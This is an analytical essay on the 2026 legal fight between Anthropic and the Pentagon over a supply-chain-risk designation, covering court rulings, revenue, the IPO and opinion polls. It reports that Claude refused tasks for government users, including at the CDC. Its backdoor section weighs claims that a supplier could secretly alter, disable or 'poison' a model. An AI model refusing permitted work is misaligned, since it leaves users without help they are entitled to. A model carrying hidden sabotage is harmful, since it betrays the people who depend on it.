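Michael's four-page memo of March 2 contains the only analysis behind the designation under the 2010 law. The file held one earlier document on risk, a contractor's preliminary due diligence report from February 26, but Lin found no evidence in it of the dangers Michael described.

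Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the talks, which began as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". The risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In the final weeks, he wrote, Anthropic used the talks for its "own public relations" and became increasingly hostile in the press. Then its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He concluded that the company had become "an unacceptable national security threat".

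The accusation about public relations has some merit. Amodei published his January essay while he was negotiating over the same two uses, and on February 12 he gave *The New York Times* an interview on the same subject. This probably put pressure on the Pentagon and helped Anthropic's image as a careful company. But Amodei had been writing about AI safety for years, and the news reports relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who could have come from either side. Michael's evidence was the public statements themselves, which cannot show that Anthropic refused in order to get the coverage, because someone who believed in the red lines would also have wanted public support.

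Michael was also a poor choice to write an impartial assessment because he was the official negotiating with Anthropic. Pentagon regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael told the court that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply chain risks, but Lin found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The Next Web, citing *The Guardian* and ProPublica, reported that Michael also held stock in Anthropic's competitor xAI.

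On the morning of March 4, two days after the memo and one day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei again, thanking him for sending a draft so quickly and saying, "I think we are very close here." The government had left this email out of the administrative record, and Lin added it at Anthropic's request. She thought it was hard to reconcile with the memo. Michael's defenders could answer that the danger came from the disputed terms, so a signed contract would have removed it. But he had also warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and a contract would not have resolved that concern.

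The email is better evidence about the government's motives than about Anthropic's, but it shows that Anthropic still wanted the contract five days after Trump's ban, when it had received enormous publicity for refusing. Lin did not describe the terms of the last draft, so her judgment doesn't show whether Anthropic had softened its position by then.

### The claim about backdoors

The Pentagon would have had good reason to worry if Anthropic could have switched Claude off during a battle, whatever the company's motives. Michael raised this possibility in his memo, and on March 17 he swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates in his next declaration. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern"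 and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of the model.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that the company hands a finished Claude model to the Pentagon or to a contractor. He said that copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type into it. An update requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. The government offered no evidence against this account. The Pentagon was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious changes, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. Ramasamy had a stake in the case, but the Pentagon controlled the systems he described and could have disproved his account if it was false.

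The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this left "trust" as the only thing that set Anthropic apart from other suppliers.

Anthropic's critics can also use Ramasamy's evidence. The red lines in the Pentagon's policy were only a contractual promise, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the promise. A company may get more credit than it deserves for a restriction that nobody can check. Still, the Pentagon spent months trying to remove these two restrictions, which it would hardly have done if it had planned to ignore them.

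### The government's arguments and Lin's answers

The government argued that the case involved "no speech or expressive conduct". It said Anthropic had turned down a contract term and the Pentagon had reacted as a customer. Some outsiders found this persuasive even though they admired the company. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) called Anthropic's stance principled, "even noble", but argued that "the refusal itself is not speech." The post left room for a different claim, since a language model is built partly out of expression and the government is not allowed to force a company to create expression.

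Lin held that Anthropic was speaking when it explained its red lines and the reasons for them to the Pentagon and the public, so her answer does not depend on whether a refusal counts as speech. The Supreme Court had already recognized, in a case about public employees' unions, that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. Lin thought Anthropic was talking about more than its own contract, because the dispute was about what limits should apply to the government's use of powerful AI. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court had also rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships.

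The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer, and courts then weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply because Hegseth had gone beyond a customer's right to stop buying and told military contractors to cut their ties with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to do that. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too.

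A harder argument for Anthropic to answer was that the Pentagon would have done the same thing if the company had refused silently. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the government acted only after he rejected its terms. It also kept negotiating after his public statements, which would be odd if the statements were the problem.

Because Lin had found that speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government had to prove that it *would* have taken the same steps without that speech, not just that it could have. She pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. The announcements came the day after Amodei's statement and attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric"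 and "arrogance". Lin concluded that Michael was trying to close a deal while his superiors made a public example of the company.

She also relied on the government's claim, in a filing, that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever rights the Pentagon had under the contract. She read this as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 at least seemed to offer a way out. The ultimatum is the government's best evidence on this point, since Hegseth tied the penalty to the contract term and made the threat before Amodei's statement of February 26. It does less to explain why the penalty extended to agencies with no role in national security.

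By Sarah Heck's account of the meeting, Hegseth's ultimatum went beyond the designation. He said he would also keep Anthropic from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. The company therefore knew before it refused that it might lose far more than one contract. Amodei may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, particularly as Hegseth had also threatened to *force* Anthropic to supply Claude, but he cannot have been entirely surprised by the wider bans. This makes the refusal better evidence of principle than if Hegseth had threatened only the contract.

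The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. Michael based this on the December 4 meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to a red line. Lin saw this as an offer to relax the usage policy, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond that policy. Both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic would have had no role in most operations, but an officer who needed an exception would have had to ask a private company for permission while events were under way. Case-by-case permission is closer to a veto than a fixed rule is, so the Pentagon's objection is understandable.

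Michael also relied on an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. According to news reports that Anthropic filed in its other case, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear from the administrative record whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or whether Claude could do the job. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to it. Lin thought the 2010 law clearly did not apply in any case, because Congress wrote it to deal with hidden sabotage by an adversary, and a supplier that openly insists on its terms is not hiding anything.

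### Why the judgment leaves Anthropic's motive open

To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin did not have to decide whether the company believed in its red lines. She quoted Michael's accusation about "public relations" as direct evidence that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, so the accusation helped Anthropic win.

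The documents were also poor evidence of Anthropic's motive. The administrative record came from the government's files, so it contains what Anthropic told officials and very little of what its executives told each other. The main exception is a memo from Amodei to his staff that leaked to the press, but he wrote it after the refusal, when he was already angry with the Pentagon and OpenAI. Lin's judgment cites no board minutes, sales forecasts or internal messages from the two days between Hegseth's ultimatum and Amodei's statement. Such records could show whether executives expected the refusal to cost the company money or win it customers.

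The case did not go to trial. Parloff reported for Lawfare that the two sides agreed Lin could decide it from the written record, so the government's lawyers never questioned Amodei or Kaplan in front of her about why they had refused.

Several of the facts in Anthropic's favor are "unrebutted", which means only that the government filed no evidence against them. How strongly this supports Anthropic depends on what the government could have known. It is strong evidence about the old contract terms, the February 24 meeting and how Claude worked on the government's own networks, because officials had the documents, were in the room or ran the systems. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's beliefs, because Kaplan could swear that the limits were part of the company's founding purpose and the Pentagon had no files to contradict him.

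### The appeals court and the question of motive

The other designation, under the 2018 law, went before Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson. In April all three declined to suspend it, and their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the Pentagon's decision. At the hearing on May 19, they disagreed openly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Henderson told the lawyers that, despite Michael's best efforts, "I do not see any evidence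 of maliciousness".

Katsas wrote the majority opinion of September 25, which Rao joined. Besides sabotage, the 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas held that this does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes passages in which he accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The remark about intentions is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because the majority assumed good faith after reading the law in a way that made motive irrelevant. Like Lin, it did not examine the company's private reasons.

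The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* takes a similar view of the law, arguing that a supplier's power to withhold technology or set conditions on it can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This argument is serious, and it applies to a sincere company at least as much as to a cynical one, because an army needs to know whether its equipment will work, whatever reasons the supplier might have for disabling it.

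The two courts also interpreted some of the same facts differently. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. Lin discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the refusals. The majority thought the questions about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed, while Lin gave more weight to Amodei's assurance that he did not object. On backdoors, Katsas agreed that a deployed model might be static, but wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber" because it will need new versions, which Anthropic will train. Lin had already noted, on the same point, that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. Whether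 that is enough depends on how well testing can find a hidden flaw in a large language model, and neither court had much evidence about that.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority also disagreed about speech. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin had considered a narrower kind of speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the talks, and a broader set of punishments that included the posts by Trump and Hegseth. A government could be indifferent to a company's views on regulation and still want to punish it for making officials look bad. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly.

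Anthropic also lost on procedure. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it had received the formal determination only on March 19, ten days after it sued. The majority held that any error in giving notice was harmless, because the company then had a chance to respond and the Pentagon rejected its arguments in June.

In her dissent, Henderson argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so that the law would cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, a company that openly refuses the Pentagon faces a penalty Congress designed for saboteurs, and fewer companies will refuse, whether or not they have principles.

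Anthropic takes up the same point in its petition for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also cites the ruling's conflict with Lin's judgment. The government had separately appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

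## What the Pentagon dispute cost and earned Anthropic

Anthropic's lawyers had to prove that the government had harmed the company, so the court papers detail what the dispute cost. The estimates are Anthropic's own, and it had reason to make the damage look large. It had reason to play the damage down when it wrote to customers, and its public statements from early March are much calmer.

### Losses that happened and losses that didn't

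Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on February 27, Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. The commonly cited $200 million was the most the Pentagon might have paid over two years, and seven months had already passed, so the actual loss was probably much smaller. Even the full amount would average $100 million a year, roughly 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion at the time.

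Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services also moved to cut off Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. A partner company that paid Anthropic several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", a phrase quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. These inquiries were not necessarily cancellations, but many defense contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude. Investors also raised concerns, although by the end of May Anthropic had found others willing to put in $65 billion.

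The largest figures are projections. Anthropic said under oath that if the government's measures stood in full, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. That estimate assumed Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. Judge Lin suspended the broad orders after about four weeks, so the estimate was never tested.

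The injunction did not save Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. Lin left the department free to change suppliers, and the narrower designation under the 2018 law stayed in force. In September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would finish by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Michael wanted to show that the Pentagon could manage without Claude, but the BBC reported in October that the department had stopped using it, which supports his account. Anthropic therefore probably lost much of its defense revenue, though more slowly than it had feared.

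In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave customers a different account on March 5, saying that the "vast majority" would be unaffected because the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. This is compatible with the sworn estimate, because Amodei was describing the letter he had just received, while the estimate covered Hegseth's far broader order, and a small minority of customers can account for billions of dollars. Still, Anthropic gave each audience the account that suited its own interests, so neither should count as a neutral measure of the damage.

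A second clash is harder to link to the dispute. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline until July 1. Fortune (2026) counted this as a second blacklisting and asked whether investors had allowed for a government willing to shut off the company's main product overnight. Hegseth posted that each passing day proved he had been right to expel Anthropic. But the order came from another department and concerned who could use the models, so it may have had little to do with the red lines.

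### The rush to download Claude

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. Claude rose from 124th in Apple's US App Store on January 28 to first on February 28. Its US downloads rose 37% on Friday, February 27, and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% and then 25%. On Saturday, after OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal, the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT was 295% higher than the day before.

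Claude's climb to first place began well before the refusal. In early February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 42nd before they aired (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*) and first entered the top ten on February 13 (9to5Mac, *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal*). Amodei's statement of February 26 therefore can't explain most of the 123 places Claude gained. The last few places are usually the hardest to gain, though, because the most popular apps have far more downloads than lower-ranked ones.

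The sources disagree about Claude's ranking between the advertisements and the refusal. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude stayed in the top ten, but Lee wrote that it rose more than 20 places between February 22 and the end of the month, which would mean it had dropped out again. If Lee is right, the effect of the advertisements was fading and the dispute deserves more of the credit for the rise.

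Claude also had other advantages that week. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing another chatbot's memory of a user, which made switching easier, and Axios reported that several product launches had already made Claude popular with businesses.

Many of the people who left ChatGPT were angry with OpenAI and may have had no strong opinion of Anthropic. Some cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group. Others accused Altman of opportunism for taking the deal after publicly supporting Anthropic's stand. People who only wanted to leave OpenAI could also have chosen Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute. Its downloads rose 9% over the same two days, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%.

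The order of events helps separate the two motives a little. OpenAI announced its deal hours after the posts by Trump and Hegseth, so Friday's 37% rise in Claude's downloads mostly came before anyone had a reason to be angry with OpenAI, and ChatGPT's downloads also rose 14% that day. This suggests that the refusal and the punishment attracted users by themselves, and that OpenAI's deal then brought in more. However, any publicity tends to increase downloads, and some of Friday's new users may simply have been curious about a company the president had just attacked.

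By about March 9, ChatGPT was back in first place, with Claude second. Claude had led for a little over a week, and 9to5Mac called the backlash "short-lived". An app's rank depends on new downloads, so Claude's fall to second does not mean that its new users had left. But even at the height of the boycott, ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level, and its mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's.

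### Subscribers and business customers

In June PitchBook (2026), a financial research company, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion, 80% of it from business customers. More than a thousand of those customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year. On these figures, individual subscribers were paying at most about $9.4 billion a year, a quarter of what businesses paid.

One customer paying $1 million a year brings in as much as more than 4,000 subscribers paying $20 a month. To replace a loss of $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" could mean, Anthropic would have needed more than 8 million new subscribers who stayed for a full year, which is more than it could have gained from a week at the top of the App Store.

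Fame among consumers might still have helped sales to businesses, since employees who like Claude at home may ask for it at work. Purchasing managers might also trust Anthropic more because it kept to its terms under pressure, or less because it antagonized the government. The revenue figures can't show how many managers reacted either way, because they combine the dispute's effects with everything else that happened to Anthropic in 2026.

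### Revenue and valuation in 2026

Anthropic's business grew much larger after the refusal. In the table, the annualized revenue for the end of 2025 and for July comes from Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The revenue for February and the valuation in late May come from Particle News, and the February valuation comes from *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's changing safety policies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The November valuation is the one at which Anthropic went public, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

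| Date | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | | |
| February 2026 | about $14 billion | $380 billion | 27 |
| Late May to early June | $47 billion | about $965 billion | 21 |
| July | over $65 billion | | |
| Third quarter | about $67 billion | | |
| November 18 | | $1.5 trillion | 22, on third-quarter revenue |

Annualized revenue projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, so one good month can exaggerate the size of a business. Weiss Ratings adds that Anthropic appears to have counted some sales through cloud companies before deducting those companies' share, which its competitors do not do. The figures are good enough to show the direction of revenue but too imprecise for close comparisons.

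Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the three or four months after the refusal, faster than it had grown in the weeks before, which could support the charge that the refusal was marketing. But Anthropic was also releasing popular products. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers, which began years before the dispute. By June, demand had left Anthropic short of computing power, so it had less to gain from publicity that attracted more customers.

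Third-quarter results also suggest that customers cared more about the models than about the company's stand. Growth slowed to 45% over three months, which would be extraordinary for most companies but which Mowshowitz considered disappointing for Anthropic. He blamed several Claude models that users disliked, problems with how long Fable retained customers' data, and the strength of OpenAI's competing model, Astra. Anthropic still held its red lines and won its case before Lin in August, so the quarter should have been a good one if its reputation for principle had been driving sales.

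The rise in Anthropic's valuation isn't much evidence that investors rewarded safety either. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argued that a premium valuation would show that the market prefers safety to speed. Investors paid about 27 times annualized revenue in February, before the ban, and between 21 and 22 times later in the year. These ratios often fall as a company grows, so the drop doesn't prove that the dispute hurt Anthropic. But the higher revenue is enough to explain the higher valuation without a premium for safety.

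In a June comparison, PitchBook scored the quality of Anthropic's business at 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI's at 4.8, yet investors were paying $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI. The comparison shows no sign that investors were paying extra for Anthropic's reputation, although the result depends heavily on how PitchBook awards its points.

Investors also seem to have paid little attention to outside safety ratings. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how SaferAI, which grades how AI developers manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score in October 2024 and again a year later. The company's valuation kept rising by hundreds of billions of dollars.

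*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes the November share sale as the largest in history. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million shares at $83 each, for roughly $79 billion before fees. The price was above the expected range. On the day Anthropic set it, a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety published a statement attacking the company's safety branding. Investors therefore bought the shares despite an open conflict with the Pentagon and a public challenge to Anthropic's reputation for safety.

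### What Anthropic told its investors

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a description of its business and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. A company that markets itself on safety might be expected to do so in this filing. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its legal form fits its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility". As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to drop a costly restriction.

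The rest of the filing presents safety as a risk to the business as well as part of its identity. Anthropic warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whichever side wins in court. Customers might delay buying Claude, decide not to buy it or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among the risks too.

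These warnings are weak evidence that the dispute was bad for business. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk, so its lawyers include almost anything plausible. Anthropic devoted about 94 pages to risks. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies routinely warn about changes in government policy, particularly if they hold government contracts. Anthropic also wrote the filing eight months after the refusal, so the filing can't show what executives expected in February.

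Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and its dangers, read Anthropic's filing closely and concluded that the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He thought it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic believed investors would like a careful company but worry about one that gave up profits. That counts against the idea that costly stands like the one in February were meant to attract investors. It also gives critics some support, because a company that plays down such sacrifices to shareholders may find it harder to make them later.

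The filing also contains a loss of about $80 billion unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the shares rose in value. According to Mowshowitz, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026.

### What executives could foresee on February 26

Anthropic was much richer at the end of 2026 than when it refused the Pentagon on February 26, but that is evidence of a commercial motive only if its executives could have foreseen the gain when they refused.

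Anthropic knew from Hegseth's ultimatum that it could lose far more than the Pentagon agreement. It could not have known that Lin would suspend most of the penalties within a month. It also could not count on OpenAI making the deal that set off the boycott of ChatGPT, because Altman had been publicly supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic might have guessed that a competitor would step in, but not that its best-known rival would do so within hours.

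By a rough estimate, the refusal would have been a poor bet as a plan to sell more subscriptions. Suppose that executives saw a one-in-five chance of losing $2 billion in 2026. The probability is invented, but the loss is at the low end of the company's sworn estimate. Adding $100 million for a year of the Pentagon agreement brings the expected cost to $500 million. To earn that from the public at $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed about 2.1 million extra subscribers for a year, before paying for the computing power they used. ChatGPT, with a mobile audience 60 times as large as Anthropic's, had about 50 million subscribers.

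The critics' better argument is about business customers. Anthropic needs the trust of companies that give Claude their confidential documents and let it write their software. Seeing Anthropic keep to its terms while the Pentagon threatened it could reassure those companies more than almost any advertisement. With revenue running at $14 billion a year, Anthropic could have covered the same $500 million with a sales increase of less than 4%. Its executives had also just seen the Super Bowl campaign succeed by presenting Claude as the more principled choice, so they could have expected a public stand to help the brand even without predicting the boycott of ChatGPT.

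However, Hegseth was threatening those business customers, since many large companies do some work for the military. His order of February 27 would also have covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power and sell to the Pentagon. If the government had enforced it fully, Anthropic might have had trouble running Claude at all, and no plausible improvement in its reputation would have made up for that.

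How much this helps Anthropic's defense depends on how seriously its executives took the threat. Soon after Hegseth's post, Anthropic told customers that the secretary "does not have the statutory authority" for such a broad ban, which the government later conceded. If Anthropic's lawyers had already told executives this by February 26, they may have considered the worst outcome unlikely and the refusal fairly safe. But an illegal order can still do serious damage before a court stops it, and Anthropic could not be sure of winning in court. It did lose when the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. The refusal looks like a bigger risk than most companies would take for their image, but a commercial motive is still possible.

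The technology newsletter Stratechery makes a version of the criticism that does not require anyone at Anthropic to have calculated what the company stood to gain or lose. It argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. Executives who held that belief could have refused the Pentagon sincerely while expecting to profit from the refusal, and seen no conflict between the two.

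## Surveys and experiments on companies that take public stands

If Anthropic refused the Pentagon for the publicity, its executives must have expected the public to side with the company and then buy more from it. They could have been fairly confident of the public's sympathy. On February 25, 2026, the day before Amodei's statement, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help to fund. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI companies should be free to restrict how the government uses their technology, while 29% thought they should have to give the military full access.

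ITIF published those figures on the day Anthropic refused, so they may have come too late to influence the decision. But Anthropic had surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI in November and December 2025, and probably knew more about public opinion than most companies do. It was much harder to predict whether sympathy would lead to sales.

### Who sided with Anthropic

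The red lines were popular in both parties. In the ITIF poll, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Three-quarters of adults also agreed with Amodei that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. In another Morning Consult poll, conducted with 2,200 adults in early March, 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force and 76% worried about AI surveillance (Rocco, 2026, *New Poll*). The advocacy group that published this poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had taken a side, since its president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation.

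Anthropic's support was weaker when pollsters made people choose between a company and the government. The progressive polling group Data for Progress (2026), the pollster Change Research (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026) and the public relations agency Team Lewis (described in Robbins, 2026) each posed a version of this choice in March. The table lists the share who sided with the company, then the share who sided with the government.

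| Poll | Sample | Question | Everyone | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | Adults aware of the dispute | Is penalizing Anthropic overreach or necessary? | 50–35 | 39–44 |
| Data for Progress, March 6–8 | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel access for military operations? | 53–39 | 36–55 |
| Data for Progress, March 6–8 | The same voters | Should it be able to compel access to analyze citizens' personal data? | 66–29 | 52–40 |
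| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47–31 | 14–62 |
| Robbins, March | 1,000 respondents | Do you approve of the supply chain risk label? | 24–48 | not given |

Republicans opposed forcing companies to help analyze Americans' data but supported forcing them to help with military operations. Anthropic's surveillance restriction was therefore easier to defend to conservatives than its weapons restriction.

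Naming Hegseth seems to have made the question much more partisan. In the Change Research poll, Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, while only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic. The same voters had also answered a general question about what should happen when an AI company objects to a military use. Of all voters, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% said the military should be able to use the technology anyway. When the question became Anthropic against Hegseth, the government's share rose to 31%, while the company's rose only to 47%. Some of that change must come from dropping the compromise option, but party loyalty probably explains much of it. Trump had also publicly attacked Anthropic by the time of the Change Research poll, which he had not done when ITIF ran its poll.

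The Team Lewis poll is the only one of these in which respondents favored the government overall. The result is believable, even though Team Lewis did not publish its exact question and was advertising its services to defense companies. "Supply chain risk" sounds like an ordinary security precaution, and people who don't know why the Pentagon used the label may assume it had a good reason. In the same poll, 61% wanted AI companies to have at least a limited say in military uses of AI, and only 24% wanted the government alone to decide. Many respondents apparently approved of both the label and the kind of influence Anthropic was asking for.

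Respondents showed sympathy for the military on other questions. In April, YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) asked 1,120 adults about Palantir's statement that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to take part in national defense, and they agreed by 52% to 20%. The survey company EMI (2026) found a much more even split when it asked whether people supported AI companies working with the government on defense: 31% did, 32% didn't and 37% had no preference. EMI surveyed several panels, the pools of volunteers from which online pollsters draw their samples, and support ranged from 22% in one to 42% in another. That 20-point difference is larger than most of the leads in the table, so a company would be unwise to plan around any single poll.

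### How many people noticed, and whether they changed their minds

Most of the public had barely followed the dispute when Anthropic refused. In the ITIF poll, 12% had heard "a lot" about it and 56% had heard little or nothing. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that 47% of 2,187 registered voters had heard of Anthropic in mid-March, compared with 74% for OpenAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know a company that the researchers had invented, so few people were falsely claiming to recognize companies. Democrats, who were more likely to agree with Anthropic, were also 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of it. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that half of the 2,000 adults surveyed in late April didn't know who Amodei was, while 12% viewed him favorably and 13% unfavorably.

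*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares trust in AI brands in April 2025 and April 2026, using Morning Consult tracking that repeats the same question over time. Anthropic's net trust, the share of adults who trust it minus the share who don't, rose by 1.4 points. OpenAI's fell by 2.2 and Gemini's rose by 6. Morning Consult interviews at most 5,000 people a month about each brand, so random error alone could move Anthropic's score by about 2 points in either direction. The dispute may therefore have had no effect on the general public's trust in Anthropic. In March and April 2026, 73% of the public still had no opinion of the company.

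Anthropic did much better in a ranking of corporate reputations by Axios and the Harris Poll, which placed it 15th of 100 well-known companies and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). Republicans' and Democrats' scores differed by 1 point for Anthropic and 12 points for OpenAI. The choice of raters and the timing help explain why Anthropic's scores were so much less partisan than the answers to Change Research. People rated only companies they already knew, with about 325 raters per company (Axios, 2026). Interviews ran from February 13 to March 3, and 13 of those 19 days came before Amodei's refusal. Anthropic was new to the list, so there is no earlier score to compare (The Washington Times, 2026). The ranking is good evidence that people who knew Anthropic liked it, but many of them probably liked it before the refusal.

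Social media gave a more dramatic impression than the surveys. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads* suggested that the lost contract might be Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years. It cited scores from Pulsar, which analyzes online conversation, on a scale where 100 is the most positive. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 before OpenAI's Pentagon deal to 63.9 afterward, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. Anthropic's lead more than doubled, but over two-thirds of the increase came from the drop in OpenAI's score.

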